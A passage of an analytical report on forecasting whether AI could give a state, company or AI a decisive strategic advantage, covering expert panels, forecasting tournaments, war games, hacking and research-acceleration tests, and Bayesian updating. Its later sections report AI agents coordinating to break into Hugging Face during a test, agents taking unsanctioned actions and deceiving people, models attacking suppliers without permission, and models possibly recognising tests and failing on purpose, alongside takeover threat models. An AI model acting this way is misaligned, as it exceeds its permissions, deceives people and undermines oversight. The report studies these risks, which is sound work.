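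Each expert should give a range. It helps to ask first for a level of capability they are 95% sure would be too little, then for one they are 95% sure would be enough, and only then for a best guess. People who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it. Experts should also be able to answer that no level would be enough, for instance because a government would probably lose control of any AI that strong.

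In the Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, experts answer questions anonymously, read one another's reasons and answer again. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. The most useful revisions often come when two experts find that they imagined different situations, such as when one pictured submarines at sea and the other pictured them in port. But the method can't correct a mistake that everyone on the panel shares.

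Finally, the organisers can test the experts on related questions that resolve soon, such as how many of the 100 networks the best AI will break into by next June. If an expert gives 90% ranges for ten such quantities, about nine of the ranges should contain the right answer. If the questions are independent, a well-calibrated expert would get four or fewer right only about once in 7,000 tries, so an expert who does that badly is almost certainly overconfident.

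For yes-or-no questions, forecasters often use the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A good score shows skill only at questions like the ones on the test, so an expert who predicts hacking results well may still be wrong about whether a conquered country would obey.

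### Four months of argument

Subject experts seldom have a record as forecasters, while most superforecasters, who earned the name by doing unusually well in forecasting competitions, don't know the subject. Sarma and colleagues conclude that there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. Because nobody could be rewarded after human extinction for having predicted it, the organisers also rewarded participants for persuasive reasoning and for predicting each other's forecasts.

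In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues reported these medians:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.4% | 3% |

The debate hardly narrowed the gap. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, quotes the organisers, who were surprised that participants still hadn't converged after exchanging millions of words, even though they had an incentive to persuade one another.

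The answers also don't show where either group would put the threshold for a DSA, partly because they are about extinction, which is a different event. A superforecaster who thinks humanity is hard to destroy could reach 0.4% by giving a 40% chance that extremely capable AI will exist and a 1% chance that it would then kill everyone. Another who doubts that such AI is coming could reach the same figure by giving a 1% chance that it will exist and a 40% chance that it would then kill everyone.

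Some of the tournament's shorter questions have since resolved. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found the two groups about equally accurate overall, which gives no reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction. Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

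### How good forecasts of AI have been

Other forecasting records are not much better. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when AI would arrive, which found no difference between experts' and non-experts' predictions. On Metaculus, a site where thousands of people forecast events, forecasts in a 2019 tournament on AI progress only narrowly beat chance, according to an analysis that Convergence Analysis discusses. Another analysis, of different AI questions, found a more favorable Brier score of 0.207, the same score someone would get by giving a probability of about 55% to everything that later happened.

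Experts can misjudge AI even while using it. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved since then, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about relying on experts' impressions.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it reported that the median panelist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

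The institute itself suspects these dates are too late. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), it concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Experts who predict that an AI will arrive too late may still be right about what it could do to a navy, so their error about dates doesn't show that their thresholds for a DSA are too high. Faster progress also gives rivals better AI, so it doesn't necessarily make a DSA easier to gain. A forecaster should correct the dates for this bias but change the threshold only if there is separate evidence about it.

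### What RAND's reviewers compared

Sarma and colleagues wanted to know how far decision-makers can trust forecasts of AGI. Language models wrote most of the first draft of their review, and the researchers then checked the citations and revised it. They compared four main methods:

| Method | Example of a result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of experts | Machines that outperform people at every task: 50% chance by 2047 | Answers depend on the wording |
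| Crowd forecasts and prediction markets | AGI as Metaculus defines it: about 2033 | The definition has to be narrow enough for someone to judge |
| Models based on computing power | AGI: about 2050 in a 2020 model, about 2030 with newer data | Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude |
| Extending measured trends | AI that can do week-long tasks: between late 2026 and the late 2020s | A trend can't show when it will break |

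They also treated the technology companies' investment as an indirect forecast, though a company may spend heavily only because it fears falling behind.

The reviewers consider it meaningful that all the methods have moved towards earlier dates, but they rate any particular date as a weak signal. No one has scored a forecast of AGI, because AGI has not arrived. A single person or team typically builds each influential forecasting model, and other researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results. Tests of AI quickly become less useful as AI models reach the top marks or are trained on the questions. The tests are also not always independent of the companies whose models they measure. OpenAI paid for a mathematics test called FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems, but the mathematicians who wrote them learned this only when OpenAI announced its model's results.

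Sarma and colleagues recommend asking more conditional questions, because a government told only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell whether its own decisions would change those odds. A panel could estimate, for example, how much more capable an attacker's AI would have to be to gain a decisive strategic advantage if the attacker's rivals first replaced their command networks.

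None of the surveys they describe asked how capable an AI must be to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The closest questions were about when human-level AI would arrive and how likely an AI catastrophe was, and the answers can't be converted into a capability threshold.

### Carlsmith's chain of probabilities

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith came closer in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He considered AI that can make and carry out plans, understands how power works in the real world, and beats the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. He then estimated six probabilities for the period up to 2070, each assuming that the earlier steps had happened:

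| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to make this AI safe than to make a dangerous version that people still want to use | 40% |
| Some of it seeks power in unintended ways and does more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
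| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying them gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10%.

When Open Philanthropy asked reviewers for their own numbers, their overall estimates ranged from far below 1% to more than 75%. Because the chain splits the estimate into steps, reviewers can compare their answers for each step and see where they disagree.

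The fifth step is the most relevant to finding a threshold, but Carlsmith's 40% for it is an average over AIs ranging from slightly better than the best people to vastly better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weakest and strongest of these AIs are equally likely to have reached the fifth step. If the weaker one would take power 10% of the time and the stronger one 70%, the average is 40%, and the capability needed for an even chance lies somewhere between them. If both would succeed 40% of the time, the average is still 40%, but neither has an even chance. To find a threshold, an interviewer would have to ask about the fifth step separately for each level of capability.

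Carlsmith's fifth step also includes cases in which many AI systems together take power from people without any one of them gaining a DSA. Because he was concerned with AI that seeks power for itself, his numbers don't cover cases in which a government or company gains a DSA by using AI that obeys it.

### Planning for several futures

Scenario planners try to choose a strategy that works in several plausible futures, rather than one that depends on a single forecast. They pick a few uncertain features of the world, give each several possible values, and examine the combinations. Convergence Analysis recommends using this method alongside forecasts of AI.

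For a DSA, a planner could combine three possible holders (a state, a company and an AI acting for itself), three leads (two months, one year and five years) and three levels of defence among the rivals (weak, average and strong). This makes 27 scenarios, and the planner can ask in each one whether a particular AI would be capable enough to gain a DSA. The combinations matter because the features affect one another. For example, a two-month lead may be worthless against well-hidden submarines but very valuable if the rivals' defences run on the leader's own software.

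As features are combined, the number of scenarios soon becomes unmanageable. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kilian and colleagues in which 14 features produced about 15 million scenarios. The researchers surveyed experts and used a computer to reduce these to four. The four scenarios reflect how the experts' opinions cluster, so they are only as reliable as those opinions.

A scenario can also be a story. *AI 2027*, which a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo published in April 2025, described step by step how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent within three years. By the end of 2025, the group had moved its estimate for superintelligence to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. Kokotajlo said the group's estimates were already later than 2027 when it published the story.

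Readers who had taken the story as a prediction had reason to feel misled. Each added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true. Moving the date doesn't refute the sequence of events, though, and someone studying thresholds can still ask whether an AI that capable could carry out each step.

### Intelligence Rising

In a strategic game, other people decide how the rivals respond, so no single author controls the story. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players, and nearly all included people who worked on AI or were training to.

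The players form four teams. Two are governments, usually the United States and China, and two are technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years:

1. Every team chooses up to two actions, such as a treaty offer, a blockade or a theft, and may keep them secret.
2. Every team divides its research effort among the projects on a "technology tree", a chart that shows which advances open the way to others.
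3. The facilitator decides what happens, using the teams' scores for military, cyber and political power, and often a roll of the dice.

The last of the tree's four levels contains "radically transformative AI", which would change society about as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report several patterns that recurred across games. Teams stole AI models or research secrets in most games, sometimes on the final turn, erasing a lead the victim had built over the whole game. Several teams often reached the last level together. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. When a team was ready to deploy its most advanced AI, the facilitators almost always offered it the chance to wait because of safety concerns, and no team took it. The best outcomes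 nearly always required governments to cooperate, and the few agreements to slow down often failed because someone cheated.

These claims come from three facilitators who also designed the game and wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the others. Most of the players were European or American, so the observation that "China" behaved more consistently than "the United States" is evidence about how Western players imagine the Chinese government.

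Even so, the games help forecasters find moves they have overlooked. A forecaster who assumes that the leader will keep a seven-month lead, or that rivals will wait quietly, should consider the attacks and the final-turn thefts, which happened just when the lead was worth most. One theft in one game is enough to show that a plan has a gap. Estimating how often real governments would act this way is much harder, because players lose nothing by starting a war in a game.

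Players often refused to believe that a single company could become rich enough to control the future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this doubt may be realistic, or may show that people find extreme outcomes hard to imagine. They point to the power the East India Company once had.

### Why a game can't find the threshold

A few games of Intelligence Rising ended early because a team gained a DSA, mainly through superior cyber power, before anyone had built the most advanced AI. The designers had decided what each level of the technology tree would allow, how cyber power would grow and what it could do, so these games don't establish that a DSA takes less than radically transformative AI.

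If a game's rules let an attack on a rival's networks succeed on a die roll of five or six, about a third of the attacks will succeed over many games. Playing another thousand games would measure that rate more precisely but wouldn't reveal anything about real networks.

The same problem affects some of the published lessons. The designers deliberately let companies race ahead unless governments acted early, and later reported that companies outpaced governments in most games. The players could have prevented this, so their failure is somewhat informative, but the rules made it likely.

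The rules of a game don't settle everything, because players can attempt whatever they like and the facilitator has to judge the result. The outcome then depends on one person's opinion, formed in a few minutes, with no range and often no written reasons. This is also expert judgement, and organisers would learn more from it if they collected it properly. When a team tried something decisive, such as a disarming strike, the game could stop while several specialists privately wrote down the probability that it would succeed and their reasons. The facilitator would roll dice to decide the result, using the average of their probabilities as the odds, and the organisers would keep the answers.

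Designers could also vary the threshold. A disarming strike would become possible at the third level of the tree in half of the games and only at the fourth in the other half, and the players would know which. If rivals attacked much earlier in the first group, the designers would learn how people behave when they believe a DSA is close, wherever the real threshold lies.

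## Reading capability tests and incidents as evidence

Only an actual attempt would show for certain whether an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). But researchers can test some of the abilities it would need, and accidents occasionally reveal things nobody thought to test. A forecaster can learn from both, provided they decide what a result would mean before they see it.

### Deciding in advance what a result would mean

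Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that today's best AI could break into a well-defended government network. A laboratory is about to try it on a replica network with defenders on watch. The forecaster first writes down how likely the AI is to get in if it really has the ability, say 80%, and how likely it is to get in without it, through luck or because the replica is too easy, say 20%. Bayes' rule then gives the new estimate:

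new estimate = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the old estimate, a is the chance of the observed result if the AI has the ability, and b is the chance of the same result if it doesn't. If the AI gets in, the estimate rises from 30% to 63%. If it fails, a is 20% and b is 80%, and the estimate falls to about 10%.

Someone who decides what a result means only after seeing it can fit it to whatever they already believe, for example by treating a success as proof that the AI is dangerous and a failure as proof that it is hiding its ability. Under Bayes' rule, if one result would raise the estimate, the opposite result has to lower it. The forecaster in the example expects a success 38% of the time, and the two possible new estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average to the original 30%.

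A test of one ability should change only the probabilities of the steps that depend on that ability. In the invented example of three routes to a DSA, the persuasion route had a 1.8% chance of success, and being persuasive enough was one of its four steps. An experiment that proved the AI was persuasive enough would raise that route's chance to 4.5% and the total chance across all three routes from 8.6% to 11%.

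Most tests also measure how capable an AI is, not how capable it would have to be. They bear on the threshold itself only when the AI faces something like the defences it would have to beat. A forecaster might commit to a list like this before the next results come out:

| Crucial capability | Test | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Replica networks | Success against defenders who use equally good AI | Repeated failure once anyone is watching |
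| AI research | Outside checks of a developer's rate of progress | Progress keeps speeding up while spending doesn't | The rate falls back to its old level |
| Persuasion | Experiments on changing minds | Officials act on the AI's advice against their own interests | Opinions change but decisions don't |
| Judgement | Open-ended tasks that experts mark | Experts would use the AI's plans | Experts keep rejecting them |

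### Hacking into simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced AI models on both short and long hacking tasks. A short task requires a single skill, such as finding and exploiting one flaw. AISI reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level short tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

In the long tasks, called cyber ranges, a model must complete many steps to take over a simulated company network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the results from spring 2026. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step range called "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

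Ten attempts are too few to establish that Mythos Preview is the better attacker. The 95% confidence interval for a model's true success rate runs from about 26% to 88% after six successes and from 7% to 65% after three.

Success rates on the short tasks would have predicted these results poorly. A model with an independent 73% chance of completing each of 32 steps would finish them all about once in 24,000 attempts. Mythos Preview did far better, presumably because most of the steps are easier than the expert tasks and because a model that fails at a step can try another way. Adding up narrow skills can also make an AI look more dangerous than it is, if the plan needs an ability that none of the tests measured, such as judging when to stop.

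The ranges don't test that kind of caution. The model starts with access to the network, and AISI notes that the ranges have no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI is adding active defences to its tests. Until those tests produce results, success on a range is good evidence that a model can carry out a long attack, but much weaker evidence that it could do so against active defenders.

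The security company Irregular uses real systems in its FrontierCyber tests. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the owners of real systems can also use the new model to defend them. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) reports that British officials are exploring advanced AI to defend government networks.

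The 226 challenges can stand for a country's computer systems. If the owners ran Astra first and repaired 80% of the 86 flaws it found, an attacker with Astra could then break into about 17 systems, half as many as an attacker with GPT-5.6 Sol could if nothing had been repaired. If the owners repaired only half of the flaws, the attacker with Astra could break into 43. An attacker who kept Astra secret from the owners could use all 86. Astra's test score is the same in all three cases, so a forecaster also needs to know whether the owners have the model and how quickly they repair their systems.

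### Tests that have become too easy

In March 2025, METR introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, and it soon became a popular way to follow AI progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR runs each model six times on each of more than a hundred software tasks, then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to how long a human expert would take. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. To locate that point, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them.

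In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below 15 and a 20% chance that it would be above 40. The longest measured by then was about five hours. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 came out, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecasts for software engineering had been much too conservative.

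She was right to expect faster progress, since the estimate had more than doubled between two models released 2.5 months apart. But the estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than the range between her low and high predictions, so she couldn't tell from it how far to revise her predictions. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with its current tasks.

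AISI had the same trouble measuring time horizons for hacking. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited how much text it could process. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

A saturated test still shows that a model is at least as good as the test can measure, but it can't distinguish between models above that level. If the forecaster with a 30% estimate thought an AI with the ability had a 99% chance of passing and an AI without it had a 95% chance, a pass would raise the estimate only to 31%.

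METR has since added much longer tasks and tasks that require more judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they add in the full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding.

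Some doublings of the time horizon matter more than others, even with better tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. So raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps. If that is right, a forecaster can use scores to rank models but can't calculate how many more doublings would bring a model to the threshold.

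The 50% figure can also mislead anyone who expects an AI to succeed by retrying. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So an AI with a ten-step plan might fail at the same step however often it tried.

### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI greatly speeds up its own development, one project might get far ahead before its rivals can respond. The best evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks from August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff.

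METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain this. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

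The result depends on how the tests are analysed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different methods give between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old pace, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also acknowledged that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that an index of easily checked tasks could exaggerate the improvement.

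Outsiders can't resolve these doubts because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a response reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended the removals by arguing that the details would help other developers go faster. That worry is reasonable, but it also means that forecasters can see the least about leads built on private research, which are the most likely to last.

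Staff surveys cannot replace the missing evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Employees gave them with little thought, and a programmer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for the same experiments to finish.

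OpenAI publishes more about individual tasks. Its *Research acceleration*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates differed widely by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

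In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses the internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the public charts are badly misleading. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks that would take a person up to about 9 minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on test scores were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while an expert who already knows the code may finish up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would still leave a three- or fourfold gap, probably because real work is messier than the tests.

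An outside experiment also suggests that AI helps without taking over. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already made this training about 30 times faster. The best two models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, improved it by about 1.5% and 1%. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1%.

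METR's findings about Anthropic changed some prominent forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi reports that Paul Christiano, who in 2014 thought it unlikely that one team could outcompete the world, now expects very rapid progress and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Thezvi thought people should generally expect superintelligence sooner but worried that some were overreacting. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that their research was speeding up, so forecasters who already believed them should have updated only a little, while those who had dismissed the claims as marketing should have updated more.

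A research speed-up helps a company gain a DSA mainly if its rivals don't have it too, because a company whose rivals speed up equally gains no extra months of lead. OpenAI's figures suggest that its AI, like Anthropic's, is doing useful research, so a forecaster should raise the probability of a fast takeoff by more than the probability that one company will gain a DSA.

### Persuasion and judgement

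Persuasion is harder to test than hacking because no computer can check whether an official has changed his mind. Generous and colleagues cite a controversial Swiss experiment in which AI changed strongly held opinions about 15% of the time. That is much more often than people usually manage, and a larger shift than it would take to swing some elections. The researchers ran the experiment covertly, so it is also evidence about secrecy, since a persuader seeking a decisive strategic advantage would have to stay unnoticed.

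An experiment like this should raise our estimate of an AI's ability to influence voters more than our estimate of its ability to control a government. A president who hands over command of an army gives up power and will have advisers who object, while a stranger who changes an opinion online gives up nothing. A test relevant to controlling a government would have an AI spend many weeks trying to persuade a team with something to lose, and would measure what the team did rather than what it said it believed.

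A bid for world domination would also take judgement about what to try next, which seldom has a quick right answer. METR reported in November that it had asked models to design new tests for AI, and that its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Neither task is much like planning a takeover, but both require choices that training on checkable answers may not teach.

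These weaknesses may not last. When a model fails every test of judgement, researchers can't easily tell how close it is to good judgement, for much the same reason that they can't measure a model that passes every test. A forecaster who treats poor judgement as the main obstacle to a decisive strategic advantage should therefore say in advance what would count as evidence of improvement.

### What a developer's danger threshold means

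AI companies promise extra safeguards when a model reaches certain capability levels, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking and Anthropic's levels for help with making chemical or biological weapons. None of these levels specifies who would use the model, how good their rivals' defences are, or how long they would have, so reaching one can't by itself show that anyone has passed the threshold for a decisive strategic advantage.

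A model can cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research without being an immediate danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. After reading METR's later findings, Cotra said that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold too (quoted in thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

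A model at OpenAI's Critical level should raise the estimates for steps that depend on breaking into computers, such as finding hidden weapons or delaying a response. Anthropic's chemical and biological levels are mostly relevant to a major strategic advantage, which is enough to cause a global catastrophe but not to rule the world. They would matter more for a decisive strategic advantage if whoever had the weapon also had a vaccine and could use it to bargain.

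A model below every capability level that companies set may still be close to giving someone a decisive strategic advantage, because the companies judge each danger separately and whoever controls the model could combine several moderate abilities.

### What the Hugging Face attack added

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to exchange messages, and many joined the attack. METR independently investigated how the agents had reasoned and worked together (METR, *Featured Research*).

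Testing one agent at a time would have missed this coordination. The coordination should raise the estimated probability that many copies of an AI could act together without a human organiser, which matters for any bid for a decisive strategic advantage that depends on large numbers of copies. The increase should be moderate because the agents were already trying to hack something. Coordination among agents assigned ordinary office work would be much more surprising.

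The attack is also evidence about how quickly defenders respond. Hugging Face disclosed it within days, before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. The victim's quick detection suggests that a plan that depends on secrecy would be hard to carry out. But OpenAI was slower than a forecaster might have assumed, even though it had the best view of the agents. It later reported that its researchers' recorded time on safety had risen by 77% between January and September, with much of the growth after the attack.

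AISI disclosed another incident in August, according to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company. Agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unsanctioned actions during one of AISI's own hacking tests and tried to deceive real people. By October AISI had changed the security of its tests. It had also found, in entirely simulated tests, that GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

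Incidents can't show how often AI agents break rules, because nobody knows how many similar agents complied or how many broke rules without getting caught. Researchers can measure a rate in simulations because they count every run, but a model may recognise a simulation and behave differently. PulseAugur, a news aggregator, lists this possibility among METR's concerns about Anthropic's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developers' work.

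A model that recognises a test might also fail on purpose. The forecaster in the earlier example gave an AI a 30% chance of being able to break into a defended network. If an AI with that ability would deliberately fail half of the time, a failed test lowers the estimate only to 24%, instead of 10%. Successes are much harder to fake, so forecasters should usually give them more weight than failures when they suspect that a model knows it is being tested.

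### Why quiet is weak evidence

So far no AI, company or government has taken over the world. This is evidence that no AI is yet capable of it, but how strong the evidence is depends on what a capable system would have done.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that some AI has already passed the threshold. If a system past it would have tried and succeeded during the last year with a probability of only 0.1, there was a 90% chance of a quiet year even with the threshold passed. Bayes' rule gives

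(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 1) = 37.5%

A year without a takeover has lowered the estimate from 40% to 37.5%. If the system would have tried and succeeded with a probability of 0.9, the same year would have lowered the estimate to about 6%.

The lower probability is easy to justify even for an extremely capable AI. If "past the threshold" means that a bid would succeed 90% of the time, an overall probability of 0.1 implies about a one-in-nine chance that the holder would try. An AI might never try if it obeys a cautious government or shares its makers' goals.

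More years without a takeover may do little to lower the estimated probability that someone already has the capability for one. If that estimate starts at 40% and a holder of the capability would have an independent 10% chance of taking over each year, ten years without a takeover would lower it to 19%. But if 80% of possible holders would never try, and the other 20% would have a 50% chance each year of trying and succeeding, the first such year would lower the estimate to 37.5%, and later years would never bring it below about 35%, because they would mostly show that any holder is one who would never try.

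A successful bid might also go unnoticed for some time, especially if it worked through persuasion or gradual dependence. If outsiders would fail to notice half of all successes within the year, the estimate would fall only to 27%, even in the 0.9 case.

Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but they warned that the absence of public news "should not provide comfort", since a country that made one would try to keep it secret. The most capable models may be just as hard for outsiders to observe. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026.

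The fact that nobody has gained a decisive advantage with AI is much stronger evidence that AI isn't yet capable enough if somebody had a pressing reason to try. A government that had the world's best AI and was losing a war would probably use everything the AI could offer. If it still lost, a forecaster should lower the probability that such AI is capable enough by far more than they would after another peaceful year.

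## Combining the estimates and deciding under the remaining uncertainty

Different methods of judging whether an AI could give someone a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) will probably produce answers in different units. A historical comparison gives a lead in years, a list of steps gives a chance of success, and a test gives a score. To combine them, a forecaster has to convert each one into a probability that this AI is capable enough to give this holder a DSA over these rivals.

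### Putting the estimates in the same form

The historical cases suggested that a holder would need a lead worth 10 to 100 years of progress at the pace of the Industrial Revolution. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and AI progress is 50 times that pace, so the lead is worth 29 years. If the forecaster gives every doubling within the range the same probability, so that a requirement of 10 to 20 years is as likely as one of 50 to 100, there is a 46% chance that 29 years is enough. The forecaster may also see only a 10% chance that progress gets that fast before the lead disappears. If slower progress would leave the lead too small, the historical estimate is 10% of 46%, or about 5%.

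The invented example with three routes gave an AI an 8.6% chance of success, well below the 50% threshold, but the forecaster was unsure about every percentage used. A computer can draw a new set of percentages a thousand times from the ranges the forecaster finds plausible. Within each set, the percentages should tend to be high or low together, since many of the steps depend on the same abilities. If the total chance of success reaches 50% in 20 of the thousand sets, there is a 2% chance that the AI has reached the threshold.

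Expert panels can estimate the required capability directly, and test results update an estimate through Bayes' rule. Upper and lower limits only rule out extreme answers.

### Counting each argument once

Aschenbrenner's claim about short leads, the historical estimate above, and most of the runs in which Sytsma's model produced a hundredfold gap all depend on AI taking over much of AI research. A forecaster who treats them as three independent pieces of evidence can make a large error.

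Suppose the forecaster starts at 5%, and any one of three arguments would raise that to 20%. That argument would change the odds from 1 to 19 to 1 to 4, multiplying them by 4.75. If the three arguments were independent, the forecaster could multiply the odds by 4.75 three times, which gives a probability of 85%. If they all restate the same assumption, the estimate should still be 20%.

The remedy is to estimate the shared assumption separately. If there is a 20% chance that AI takes over most AI research, a 60% chance that the AI in question is past the threshold in that case, and a 2% chance otherwise, then

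0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 2% = 13.6%

The historical comparison, the panel and the tests can all help with the 60% and the 2%, but the 20% enters only once.

### Weighting and averaging

Suppose that after this correction a forecaster has three estimates for the same AI: 2% from history, 20% from an expert panel and 50% from an analysis of the rivals' defences. The forecaster gives them weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The pooled estimate is

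0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.2 × 50% = 17%

The weights reflect how likely the forecaster thinks each analysis is to be the right one. There is no record of past DSA forecasts to base the weights on, so it helps to publish them and let readers try their own. With equal weights, the pooled estimate is 24%.

The forecaster should report the range of estimates, 2% to 50%, along with the combined estimate of 17%. The 50% estimate contributes 10 of the 17 points despite having the smallest weight, so it is the one to check first. If a reviewer found a mistake in it and lowered it to 20%, the combined estimate would fall to 11%.

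Some forecasters instead take the weighted geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 9%. The plain average makes sense if one of the three analyses is right and the others are mistaken, while the geometric mean makes more sense if all three are rough estimates of the same quantity. It isn't obvious which is true here, and using the geometric mean instead of the plain average nearly halves the estimate.

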